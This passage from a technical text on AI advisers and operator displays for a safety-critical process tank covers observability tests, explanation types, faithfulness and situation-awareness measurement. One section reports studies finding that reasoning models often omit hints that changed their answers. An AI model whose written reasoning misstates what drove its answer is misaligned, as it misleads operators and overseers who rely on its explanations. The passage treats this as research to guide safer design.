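Let p be the tank's pressure above the limit at which air can enter, and r the rate at which it is falling. While nobody changes the valve or the pump, r stays roughly constant, so

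dp/dt = −r and dr/dt = 0

and the time left is p ÷ r. Suppose, again for illustration, that when the alarm sounds the pressure is 60 mbar above the limit and falling at 6 mbar a minute. The time left is 60 ÷ 6 = 10 minutes, the 600 seconds of the time budget. (These pressures fit a tank that starts 72 mbar above atmospheric pressure with a gas space of 28 cubic metres, slightly different from the one in the earlier hand calculation but with the same pump and the same 12-minute window.)

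A single reading of 60 mbar cannot give that answer because it doesn't show r. At the same reading, if the tank is fuller and the gas space is half the size, the pressure falls at 12 mbar a minute and only 5 minutes remain. If the pump is running at half speed, the pressure falls at 3 mbar a minute and 20 minutes remain. With a second reading, the operator can calculate r. If the pressure was 66 mbar a minute ago and is 60 now, r is 6 mbar a minute.

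Vinod and colleagues' test generalises this reasoning. Write each displayed quantity as a row of numbers that shows how it depends on p and r, and add a row for each rate of change that the user can work out. The rank of the resulting matrix, which they call the user information index and write as Γ, counts the independent quantities the user can reconstruct. A display S is sufficient if adding the task's own quantities would not raise the index:

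Γ(S) = Γ(S ∪ task)

To find the time left, the operator needs both p and r. A live pressure display gives the row [1, 0] for the pressure and [0, −1] for its rate of change. The rank is 2, and adding p and r does not change it, so the display passes. A display of the rate alone gives only [0, 1], because that rate is constant. The rank is 1, and adding the pressure would raise it to 2, so this display fails. The operator would know that the pressure was falling at 6 mbar a minute but not how much further it had to fall.

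Vinod and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to stay above a minimum speed. Displaying its position is sufficient because the user can work out the speed from the change in position, but displaying its acceleration is not, because the user would also have to know the starting speed. Of the 15 possible combinations of four sensors, 12 are sufficient. The designer can then choose the smallest of these to avoid overloading the operator with data. The group also applied the method to a standard model of a power grid.

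The test overestimates people by assuming that the user can work out rates of change. A live pressure number is enough in theory, but an operator who glances at it gets only one reading and has to remember an earlier value and when it appeared. A trend line removes the need to remember, and a display of the minutes left also removes the need to divide.

Measurement error makes the history even more important. If the gauge can be wrong by 1 mbar either way, two readings ten seconds apart may not show whether the pressure is falling, because it falls only 1 mbar in that time. By the time of the alarm, the pressure has fallen 12 mbar in two minutes. Readings from the same gauge two minutes apart put the rate between 5 and 7 mbar a minute and the time left between about 8½ and 12 minutes. The trend on the screen should therefore include the minutes before the alarm.

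Operators also need time to think, so *Delay-incorporating observability and predictability analysis of safety-critical continuous-time systems* (Eskandari, Dumont and Wang, 2015) includes the user's processing delay in its version of the test. For example, if ten minutes remain and the operator takes one minute to work that out, nine minutes are left.

Time left is also a better trigger for action than pressure. The time budget's deadline for stopping the pump is two minutes before air can enter, when the pressure in the less full tank is 12 mbar above the limit. Operators taught to stop the pump at that pressure would have only one minute left in the fuller tank. A rule to stop the pump when two minutes remain works for both tanks.

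All these results depend on how the analyst defines the task. Vinod, Summers and Oishi, in *User-interface design for MIMO LTI human-automation systems through sensor placement*, point out that users have vastly different requirements in normal and abnormal operation, so a display that is adequate for routine running may fail in an emergency. The 2020 method gives more information to users who trust the automation less, while users with high trust may get only what the task requires. If the defined task doesn't include checking the automation's advice, the operators most inclined to accept that advice may get the least help in spotting its errors.

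### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve's electrical actuator had power. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost more than a third of its coolant capacity, and part of the core melted.

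The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open during earlier testing. IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position. Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* recommends a switch on the valve, with an alarm if the valve's position doesn't match its command.

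A formal test could have caught this fault, but only if the analyst had thought of it. If the analyst models the valve as always moving as commanded, the display passes because the light gives operators all the information they need. The display fails once the model includes a valve that can stick, because the light is off whether the valve is shut or stuck open, and operators must respond differently in each case. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* describes formal verification as proving properties of "an appropriately scaled model" of a system, so the proof does not cover anything the analyst has left out of the model.

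For the tank, the model should therefore include a nitrogen valve that sticks, a pressure gauge that freezes and a supply reading that is out of date. The false valve reading at Milford Haven shows that such failures continued after 1979. An AI adviser that uses the same instruments doesn't remove the problem. If it mistakes the command signal for the valve's actual position, it can explain its reasoning accurately and still be wrong. The operator needs an independent reading, such as the nitrogen flow, to detect the error.

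Even with a complete model, the proof shows that the information is present, not that the operator has taken it in. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* sets out Endsley's ten categories of failure in situation awareness. A display test deals directly with one of them, unavailable data. The operator may also fail to look, misread the number, forget it, fit it into a wrong idea of the fault, or assume that a trend will continue when it won't. Nobody can rule out these errors from the design drawings, so the plant also has to question operators during simulator runs.

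A failed test is more conclusive, because no training will enable an operator to distinguish two conditions that require different actions but look identical on every source the operator has. Before drawing that conclusion, the analyst has to consider all the sources. Eskandari and colleagues assume that the user knows only what the display shows, but a real operator can also telephone someone beside the tank.

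### Whose awareness counts

That telephone call raises an objection to the whole approach. A control room contains several people and a great deal of equipment, and no one person knows everything that keeps the plant safe. In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) developed the idea that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On this view, treating the operator as a broken component is the same mistake as blaming an accident on whoever was at the controls.

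Endsley reviewed this and other criticisms in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* and replied that they rest on misunderstandings of the three-level model, which does not place awareness strictly inside the head. Some critics were not persuaded, noting that Endsley's diagram still reduces the environment to a single arrow leading into a box labeled awareness.

The dispute has practical consequences for the tank. Suppose a maintenance technician has closed a valve on the backup nitrogen line and logged it, but the control-room screen still shows the backup as ready. The system as a whole contains the right information, but the operator, who is about to rely on the backup, does not have it. An analyst in the distributed tradition would look for the broken link between the log and the control room. An analyst using Endsley's model would record a failure of perception because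 the data were not available. Both would tell the plant to connect the log to the screen or to require a call.

The distributed view is better at finding such gaps, because the analyst has to ask who or what holds each item in the table and how it reaches the person who needs it. It also gives a reason not to test operators alone if they will work as a crew. But it gives no reason to drop the requirement on the individual operator. A log does not detect falling pressure, and the adviser leaves the action to the operator. Any information about the backup supply held elsewhere in the system has to reach the operator before the operator decides to depend on that supply.

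## Choosing explanations of the possible actions

The tank operator has 60 seconds to read the adviser's explanation and check it against the plant, so the explanation must be short and answer the right question. Designers have little data on reading times. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, knew of only one publication on explainable AI (XAI) that measured how long users take to understand an explanation.

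### Six kinds of explanation

Suppose the adviser recommends opening the nitrogen valve to 40%. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) At the current supply pressure, that lets in 10 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, enough to replace the liquid the pump removes. The adviser could explain the recommendation in at least six ways.

| Kind | On the tank operator's screen | Question it answers |
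|---|---|---|
| Weights on inputs | Pump speed +13.5 points, supply pressure +6.5 points | Which readings moved the recommendation? |
| Past case | 12 May: same fall in pressure, valve set by hand to 38%, pressure steady within two minutes | Has this happened before, and what worked? |
| What would change the advice | If the supply pressure collapses, start the backup and slow the pump instead | When does this advice stop applying? |
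| Predicted trajectories | A pressure curve for each possible action | What will happen if I do this, or something else? |
| Link to a procedure | Loss of nitrogen, step 4: set the valve by hand | What is the plant's approved method? |
| Free text | A paragraph on the fault, the setting and the reasons | Almost anything |

The best-known way to calculate weights is SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the readings. Suppose the model's average recommendation is 20%, because the pump usually runs slower and the supply pressure is usually a little higher. With only the pump speed at its present value, the model would recommend 32%. With only the supply pressure at its present value, it would recommend 25%, and with both it recommends 40%. The weight on pump speed is its average effect over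 the two orders in which the readings could change:

½ × [(32 − 20) + (40 − 25)] = 13.5 points

The same calculation gives the supply pressure a weight of 6.5 points. The two weights add up to 20 points, which is the difference between the average recommendation and this one.

An operator can read two bars in seconds, but they show how the model weighted its inputs, not what is happening in the tank. If the nitrogen source were failing, this model might respond to the low supply pressure by recommending that the valve be opened wider and wider. The supply pressure would then get a large weight, and an operator could easily conclude that the recommendation accounted for the problem, when no valve setting would help. Kotriwala and colleagues also raise a technical doubt. SHAP varies the inputs separately, so it can feed the model combinations that never occur in a plant, such as a pump at full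 speed with no flow in the pipe after it. Nobody knows how much this distorts the weights.

Kotriwala and colleagues thought past cases were more promising for process plants. But the operator needs time to judge whether the old situation matches the present one. For the tank, the obvious comparison is misleading, because the pressure falls in much the same way whether the controller or the source has failed. Serious faults are also rare, so the archive may hold no good match, and software that always displays the nearest case will then display a poor one.

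An explanation of what would change the advice, called a counterfactual, can fit on one line. For the tank, the useful counterfactual is about the supply pressure, because that reading distinguishes the two faults. Software that searches for the smallest change in the inputs might instead find, for example, that the adviser would recommend nothing if the tank pressure were 70 mbar above the limit rather than 60. This is accurate but useless, because the operator cannot simply set the pressure to that level.

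Predicted trajectories come from a model of the process, so they explain the action and not the adviser's calculation. A simple gas balance is enough for the tank:

dp/dt ≈ (P ÷ V) × (nitrogen in − liquid out)

P is the absolute pressure in the tank, about 1,070 mbar, and V is the gas volume, about 28 cubic metres. Each cubic metre an hour of imbalance therefore changes the pressure by about 0.6 mbar a minute. If the operator acts as the alarm sounds, with the pressure 60 mbar above the limit, the balance gives these results:

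| Action | Controller failed, source healthy | Source failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls 6 mbar a minute, air can enter in 10 minutes | Same |
| Open the valve to 40% | Steady | Falls 6 mbar a minute, 10 minutes |
| Open the valve to 40% and halve the pump speed | Rises 3 mbar a minute | Falls 3 mbar a minute, 20 minutes |
| Open the valve to 20% and halve the pump speed | Steady | Falls 3 mbar a minute, 20 minutes |
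| Stop the pump and leave the valve shut | Steady | Steady |

The third row covers the mistake of the operator who followed the advice and also slowed the pump. A curve that rises when it should level off would have shown the problem in advance. But an adviser will probably draw only the curves for the fault it has diagnosed. If the diagnosis is wrong, a level line will reassure the operator while the pressure keeps falling. Operators also can't study ten curves in a minute, so the first screen should probably show only the recommended action and one alternative.

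A link to a procedure takes little of the operator's time if it opens at the right step. It shows the operator what the plant has approved, but it also makes the AI system's diagnosis seem more authoritative, even though the procedure doesn't confirm that diagnosis. For example, the steps for a failed controller may be correct for that fault, but they won't help if the source has failed instead.

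Free text is attractive because it can combine all of these. It is also the hardest kind to take in at a glance, because the operator has to read all of it to find out whether it contains anything important. An operator who reads 240 words a minute needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word paragraph, before starting to check it. A language model writes just as fluently when its content is wrong, so the operator cannot tell from the style whether the explanation is right.

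### What operators in the EXPLAIN project wanted

Much of the evidence from working operators comes from EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with 15 partners and eight industrial use cases. Researchers evaluated one prototype with 14 control-room operators in Sweden. Eight worked in copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore, and six in pulp production, where a digester cooks wood to remove lignin. The AI predicted copper recovery for the flotation operators and the pulp's Kappa value, a measure of the lignin left, for the pulp operators. The screen showed the prediction, the accuracy of past predictions, each sensor's weight in the prediction and the sensor trends.

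In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), operators saw one part of the screen at a time and said aloud what they thought it showed. The researchers then covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only 4 of 13 used the explanations, while the others looked at the sensors they rely on every day. (The fraction is approximate because the paper's counts for the two plants don't match its list of participants.) All eight flotation operators struggled to find the right information, and it took several follow-up questions to learn that this was because the screen left out sensors they normally use.

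In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) analysed the interviews and found that most operators did not understand the weights at first sight. Those who knew less about AI thought a heavily weighted sensor was a cause of the predicted change, so they could not see why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Some operators read the bands on the accuracy display as the limits within which they should keep the process. Even after the researchers had corrected this, operators generally didn't use the bands to judge the forecast. Most also believed that the model would adjust the important variables by itself, probably because much of their existing automation does. An operator of the tank who believed this might wait for the adviser to open the valve.

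The operators wanted to compare several variables in one chart, as they do in their current systems. They also wanted an easy way to give feedback and to learn what effect it had. *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, which reports design work with pulp operators, similarly recommends insights operators can use immediately, a choice of models and quick feedback.

Another part of the project started from how operators already solve problems. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants, for an hour each during their shifts. When something deviated, the operators first plotted related variables for up to the last eight hours. If that didn't reveal the cause, they looked back weeks, months or even a year for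 a similar situation to see what had worked.

The researchers then built a prototype that showed the weights alongside the five most similar past cases in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32. Five operators tried it in February 2024. Four said the weights and cases together helped them most in understanding the prediction. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the past cases alone and one chose both. The operators wanted more context for each case, such as its date, whether the data came from sensors or the laboratory, and any outside influence on the process. The prototype had some sensor names wrong, which the researchers discovered too late to fix, so the results are better evidence of what operators like than of whether they could solve a problem with it.

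Five operators at the Boxberg power plant in Germany viewed weights more favourably. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed them a screen that flagged unusual conditions, then interviewed each for about 15 minutes and asked for ratings from 0 to 4. The most helpful explanation was a chart of how much each signal contributed to the anomaly. Operators also liked a comparison of each signal's actual and expected trends, which their current screens do not offer.

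This need not contradict the Swedish results. At Boxberg, a large contribution meant that a signal was behaving oddly, so the control room knew where to send someone to look. In the forecasting studies, the weights described how a model had arrived at a number. They helped operators choose which sensors to check first, but operators who knew less about AI often mistook the weights for causes. For the tank, showing which signals look abnormal could help with the diagnosis, but the weights behind the 40% would do little to help operators decide what to do.

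The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends combining several methods and suiting the level of detail to the user's expertise. It advises designers to show past cases and the uncertainty of predictions, to match operators' cause-and-effect thinking, and to assess the AI's accuracy separately from the quality of its explanations. It adds that comparisons with the past are especially useful when time is not critical. A digester operator, who may wait hours to see the effect of a change, has time to browse past cases. Because the tank operator has to act sooner, past cases for that job should be shown in training or only when the operator presses a button.

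All these studies were small, and none put operators under the time pressure of an emergency. The prototypes forecast or flagged conditions but didn't recommend a valve setting. The studies are good evidence of how operators misread explanations, because even a few misreadings show that a design can fail, but they are much weaker evidence that any design works.

### Power grids, railways and air traffic control

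Operating a network has other requirements. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes them, drawing on scenarios worked through in a workshop with representatives of power grid companies, two national railways and Portugal's air traffic service. It is a perspective paper, not a survey of operators.

When a line is overloaded, power grid engineers have a very large number of options. They can reconnect parts of the grid, change which generators run, limit consumption or use batteries. At present they explore these options by hand and test them in a simulator. They need to know how each option would affect the rest of the grid and whether it is available now, since some switches must cool down before they can be used again. They also need to know the latest time they can decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action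 takes to work. For the tank's valve, this is the 480-second limit from the time budget, which an explanation can show as a countdown.

On a busy railway, changing one train's speed, route or platform can delay others far away. Dispatchers may also know about priorities that the AI doesn't. They therefore benefit from seeing alternative schedules and from having the AI check a plan of their own. In air traffic control, supervisors decide when to split or merge airspace sectors. The information they need is scattered over several systems. The proposed assistant would show possible sector layouts on a map, and supervisors could ask for reasons and adjust the plan.

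Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations often fall short because users have to take them on trust, and that operators should be able to explore the options themselves. They admit there is little evidence on how greater transparency affects response time, workload or awareness. Exploration suits a grid engineer planning for the afternoon better than an operator with ten minutes before air enters a tank. Progressive disclosure could be a compromise, with the screen showing the essentials first and further detail in stages. The tank operator could then do most of the exploring in training, by trying different pump speeds and watching the adviser's setting change.

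### How the CISC adviser works

Abbas and colleagues built the adviser behind the tank example in a European project called CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems). It combines a model that people can inspect with one that they can't, in these steps:

1. **Finding the fault.** A dynamic influence diagram is a network of linked variables, which experts built from the physics of the plant. It repeats the network for successive moments, so that earlier conditions affect the present estimate. From the current readings, it calculates the probability of each fault.
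2. **Choosing the procedure.** The diagram assigns each combination of action and fault a utility, a number for how good the outcome would be. It then selects the action with the highest expected utility, and the software displays the relevant step of the procedure.
3. **Calculating a setting.** If the step calls for adjusting a valve, a reinforcement-learning agent proposes an exact opening. The agent has learned by trial and error, with a penalty that grows as the process moves away from its set point. Its inputs include recent readings and earlier control actions. Different agents specialise in different faults, and only the relevant one runs.
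4. **Checking the setting.** The diagram divides quantities into intervals, so it can recommend only a range. The operator sees the agent's exact setting only if it lies inside that range.
5. **Displaying the advice.** A suggestion box gives the predicted cause, sometimes before any alarm, with a shortened procedure. A button for acknowledging the advice blinks whenever the suggestion changes.

The second step uses the formula

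EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, U(a, h) is its utility if fault h is present, and P is the probability of that fault given the readings. Suppose, for illustration, that opening the valve scores 100 if the controller has failed and 0 if the source has. Starting the backup and slowing the pump scores 60 and 80, because it works in both cases but costs some production. If the controller is the culprit with 80% probability, the valve scores 80 and the backup scores 60 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 64, so the adviser recommends the valve. If a low supply pressure then cuts that probability to 10%, the valve scores 10 and the backup 78.

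The two options are equally good when the probability is two-thirds. The designer can use this threshold, which comes from the same calculation as the recommendation, to explain what would change the advice. The screen might show the current probability, the probability at which the advice would switch, and the supply pressure as the reading most likely to change that probability.

The exact setting is harder to explain. Abbas and colleagues call the reinforcement-learning agent a black box and treat the range as an added safety barrier. A check against an illustrative range of 35% to 45% would block a proposal of 55% but let through 44% when 36% was right. The check also protects poorly against bad data. If the pump-speed reading freezes at full speed, both models may use it and agree on a setting that is twice what the tank needs, so their agreement would not be evidence that the setting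 is right.

### Faithfulness

The diagram's explanation of its choice is faithful, in that it describes what actually produced the recommendation. A faithful explanation can still be unclear or accompany bad advice. If the advice is bad, an accurate account of the reasons behind it at least gives the operator a chance to spot the error.

A clear but unfaithful explanation removes that chance. Suppose the agent's setting depends heavily on the time of day, because the pump ran at full speed every afternoon in its training data. One afternoon the pump is running at half speed, and the agent still proposes 40%. The explanation on the screen is that this setting will replace the liquid leaving the tank. The operator checks the supply pressure, finds it normal and opens the valve, and the tank pressure starts to rise by 3 mbar a minute. With no explanation, the operator would have had more reason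 to compare the setting with the pump speed, or to open the valve in small steps. Instead, the operator spent the available time checking a false reason, which also made the advice look better founded than it was.

An unfaithful explanation can still help by accident. For example, it might prompt an operator to check the supply pressure and find that the supply has failed, which makes the operator safer however the adviser reached its answer. This benefit justifies showing the supply pressure on the screen as a check, but not presenting it as the adviser's reason.

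Designers can make an explanation less faithful to the model while trying to make it easier to understand. In the 2024 EXPLAIN flotation study, the model's inputs included the day of the month, which puzzled the operators. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such variables may be unsuitable for users with little experience of machine learning. They also suggested that explanations built on the variables operators consider essential can give them a basis for judging predictions, even where the model works differently. But a large weight on the day of the month would be a sign that the model had learned a coincidence, and somebody at the plant would need to know. Leaving the variable out of the explanation would make the screen easier to read but would hide that sign. Retraining the model without the variable is a better remedy.

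Operators' ratings cannot detect this problem, because someone who sees only the explanation has nothing to compare it with. Engineers can test for it offline. For the tank, they can halve the pump speed in the adviser's input and see whether the recommended opening halves too. If it doesn't, an explanation that cites pump speed is unfaithful. They should also vary inputs that the explanation leaves out, such as the time of day, and check that the recommendation stays the same.

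Language models need this test more than most, because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave multiple-choice questions containing hints to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the research organisation METR, was more encouraging. It found that when a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it.

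Newer models have replaced those in both experiments, so the percentages should not be applied to a current adviser. The pattern is still useful. Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer.

In many plants the language model would only put another model's recommendation into words, as in the text that Dix and colleagues added to the Boxberg screen after their interviews. It has no access to the other model's reasons beyond the data it receives, so if it receives a setting of 40% and a list of readings, any reason it gives for that setting is a guess. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook describes language models as a promising interface but warns of invented content and excessive reliance. A fixed sentence with blanks for the live values is duller but much easier to verify.

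One reply is that the operator doesn't need the adviser's reasons, because the plant can check the advice against a process model instead. Grid engineers already test their own solutions this way. On the tank, the gas balance would show the afternoon error immediately, because the valve would let in 10 cubic metres an hour and the pump would remove only 5, so the pressure would rise. This check works however the adviser arrived at its setting, and a computer can run it before the operator sees the advice.

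For a process as simple as the tank, the reply is largely right, but the check depends on the model and its readings. If a gas balance assumes the source is working, it will show a setting as acceptable even when that setting delivers no nitrogen. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook warns that simulations of complex processes cannot fully capture outside disturbances or natural variation, so operators cannot fully trust the adjustments the simulations prescribe. A process model also does not predict what the adviser will recommend next, which the operator needs to know before changing the pump speed. A plant that uses a process model should therefore feed it readings from independent instruments where possible, and keep testing whether the adviser's explanations are faithful.

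### A first screen for the tank

For the tank, these findings favour a short explanation built from a predicted result, the assumption behind it and the condition that would change the advice. The first screen might contain:

- **Action:** the controller has probably failed. Set the nitrogen valve to 40%.
- **Check first:** nitrogen supply pressure, with its live reading and normal range.
- **Expected result:** the pressure stops falling. If it doesn't, start the backup supply and slow the pump.
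- **If the pump speed changes:** wait for a new valve setting.
- **Time limit:** start within 8 minutes of the alarm, or stop the pump.

A small chart beside the text could show the pressure so far and the predicted curve, with any band around the curve labelled as uncertainty, not an operating limit. The procedure would be one click away, and the weights and past cases would stay off the first screen. Engineers can check every line against the diagram, the gas balance or the time budget, and none of it requires a language model.

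## Measuring situational awareness in a simulator

The nitrogen supply pressure is now on the tank operator's first screen, but operators may still overlook or misinterpret it. The plant can test for this by cutting off the nitrogen supply in a simulator and asking the operator questions about the state of the process, called probe questions. An analyst then scores the answers against the simulator's record. The main methods differ in when the operator gets the questions and whether the operator can look at the screens while answering.

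### SAGAT: freezing the run

Endsley developed the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). It has five steps:

1. The analyst turns the operator's information needs into questions about perception, comprehension and projection.
2. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the instructor freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
3. The operator answers a set of questions from memory.
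4. The screens come back and the run continues from where it stopped.
5. The analyst compares each answer with the true state of the simulated plant at the freeze.

Suppose the tank's controller has failed and the freeze comes three minutes after the alarm, when the time budget expects the operator to have finished the diagnosis but not yet to have acted. With the same illustrative figures as before, the questions might be these:

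| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How far is the tank pressure above the limit? | 42 mbar |
| Perception | Is the nitrogen supply pressure normal or low? | Normal |
| Comprehension | Why is the tank pressure falling? | The controller has failed |
| Projection | If nobody acts, when can air enter? | In 7 minutes |
| Projection | And if you only halve the pump speed? | In 14 minutes |

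The analyst can check answers about perception against the simulator's log, and the instructor knows the cause of the fault. To check projections, the analyst can copy the frozen state and run it forward. The analyst also has to decide before the run how accurate an answer must be. An operator who remembers 40 mbar instead of 42 would do nothing differently, but one who thinks 12 minutes remain when there are fewer might wait too long.

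SAGAT is good for finding out which part of the operator's situational awareness is missing. The screens are blank, so the operator can't look up answers, but this also makes SAGAT partly a memory test. An operator who has forgotten the supply pressure but always checks it before touching the valve would score badly despite acting safely.

The freeze can also change the rest of the run. A question about the supply pressure is a strong hint to look at it when the screens return. A two-minute freeze also gives the operator extra time to think while the tank pressure stands still, equal to a fifth of the 600 seconds available. The plant should therefore measure response times in separate runs without freezes. It should also freeze some runs in which nothing is wrong, or operators will learn that a freeze means trouble.

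### SPAM: asking while the run continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. A signal alerts the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The analyst records whether the answer is correct and how long it took. A quick correct answer suggests that the operator either knew it or knew exactly where to look. The delay before accepting the question roughly indicates workload.

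This is closer to real control-room work, where operators don't have to memorise numbers that are on the screen. But answering the questions takes time away from handling the emergency. Three questions at 20 seconds each would take a minute, which is all the time the tank operator has to read and check the adviser's explanation. Operators can also postpone a question until things calm down, so the analyst learns least about the busiest moments.

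*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used SPAM on the simulated formaldehyde plant from which the tank example came. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked in four groups with different alarms and procedures, and one group had an AI adviser. The team's follow-up paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), lists the questions. Participants began by saying which alarm to verify first, and why. They then answered "Why do you think the PAL01 alarm is activated?" and said what they intended to do. After acting, they predicted what would change.

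Some participants found the questions intrusive, particularly when they were short of time or facing many alarms. The researchers still thought that SPAM gave them better insight into awareness at critical moments than SAGAT or SART would. But their version shows how easily a study can depart from the method. The questions were open, so someone had to judge the answers. Most participants were questioned at around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but the group with the AI adviser could get the first question as early as the 2nd minute, because the advice came early. Differences in scores between the groups could therefore come partly from the timing. That group was also asked whether it was clear what the adviser expected them to do, and answers to that question cannot be checked against the simulator's record.

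### SART: self-rating

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own experience after the run. The full version has ten ratings, each from 1 to 7. Three concern demand (D), meaning how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four concern supply (S), the attention the operator could bring to it, and three concern understanding (U), including the quality of the information. The score is

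SA = U − (D − S)

and can range from −14 to 46.

Suppose one tank operator suspects that the nitrogen source has failed, finds the situation difficult and gives ratings that add up to U = 12, D = 16 and S = 22. The score is 12 − (16 − 22) = 18. Another operator opens the valve to the failed source, believes that the problem is solved and gives ratings that add up to U = 18, D = 8 and S = 18. This operator is wrong about the tank but scores 18 − (8 − 18) = 28, ten points higher than the first.

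SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the simulator run. Amazu and colleagues report that participants found the questionnaires between scenarios a relaxing break. But operators can't rate their awareness of things they don't know they missed, and a good outcome can make them think they understood more than they did. The ratings are most useful when compared with answers to probe questions, because an operator who is confident and wrong is less likely to check than one who is unsure.

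### SACRI and the Process Overview Measure

A method that works in one setting may not suit another. Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement* reviewed techniques for military command systems, including SAGAT and SART, and concluded that no valid and reliable technique yet existed for that setting. SAGAT began in fighter cockpits, where a pilot follows a few fast-moving objects. A control-room operator follows many quantities that change more slowly, and needs to know their trends more than their exact values.

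The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) adapts the SAGAT freeze to nuclear control rooms. The operator says whether a quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same compared with the recent past, how it compares with normal operation, and where it will go in the next few minutes. These comparisons suit a slow process, but "recent" is vague. The tank pressure, for example, has fallen over the last three minutes but hardly moved over the last three seconds. Like SAGAT, SACRI also depends on the operator's memory and risks giving hints.

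The Process Overview Measure deals with the vagueness by having process experts prepare the questions from plots of simulator runs. At a pause, the operator answers whether a quantity increased, decreased or stayed the same. Each question about the past or future covers about three minutes. A change counts only if operators could see it on their displays, it is large compared with the fluctuations in a normal run, and it represents the main trend. In trials on a full-scale simulator, the measure detected differences between experimental conditions, and the experts agreed well enough on the scoring.

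The measure shows well whether operators are monitoring the plant, but it takes a lot of expert time and covers only part of what they need to know. A tank operator could report every trend correctly without knowing whether the controller or the nitrogen source had failed. Questions about trends also don't cover whether the main safety functions and power supplies are available. The plant would have to add questions about the cause and about equipment such as the backup supply.

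### Scoring the answers with signal detection

Counting correct answers can mislead. Suppose a freeze covers 20 plant variables, of which 12 have changed. An operator who knows nothing and answers "changed" every time scores 60%. SACRI therefore uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can distinguish two conditions from how ready they are to report one of them.

The theory assumes that the operator has an imprecise impression of how much each variable has moved. A steady flow may seem to have drifted, and a real change may make little impression. The impressions of unchanged variables form a bell curve, and those of changed variables form a second, overlapping bell curve with a higher average. The operator reports a change whenever an impression exceeds some personal cut-off.

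The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The analyst works it out from the answers:

- The operator reports 9 of the 12 real changes, a hit rate of 75%. In a bell curve, 75% of cases lie above a point 0.674 standard deviations below the average, so the cut-off is that far below the average for changed variables.
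- The operator wrongly reports 2 of the 8 unchanged variables, a false-alarm rate of 25%. The cut-off is therefore 0.674 standard deviations above the average for unchanged variables.

The two distances add up to about 1.35. As a formula,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.674 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.35

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell changed variables from unchanged ones. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% hits and 16% false alarms.

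A second operator who reports 11 of the changes and 4 false ones has a d′ of 1.38. This operator tells real changes from false ones about as well as the first but is more willing to report a change. The plant should record both rates as well as d′, because missing a real fall in pressure is usually worse than checking a pressure that is steady.

A d′ from one freeze is very imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the first operator runs from about 0.1 to 2.6, which is compatible with anything from almost no awareness to very good awareness. If an operator reports every change, the formula gives infinity, so analysts must adjust the counts slightly to get a usable number. The score also weights all 20 variables equally, although the three changes the first operator missed might be trivial or might include the collapse of the nitrogen supply.

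### How well the methods detect differences

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM. One test was how often each method detected a difference that researchers had reason to expect, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes during the run, enough participants and a separate analysis of each level or question. SPAM's rate was 64%. SACRI detected the expected difference in three of four studies, which are too few to support a firm conclusion.

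Endsley also found that SPAM's questions harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found any. Neither SPAM nor SACRI scores correlated significantly with SART ratings.

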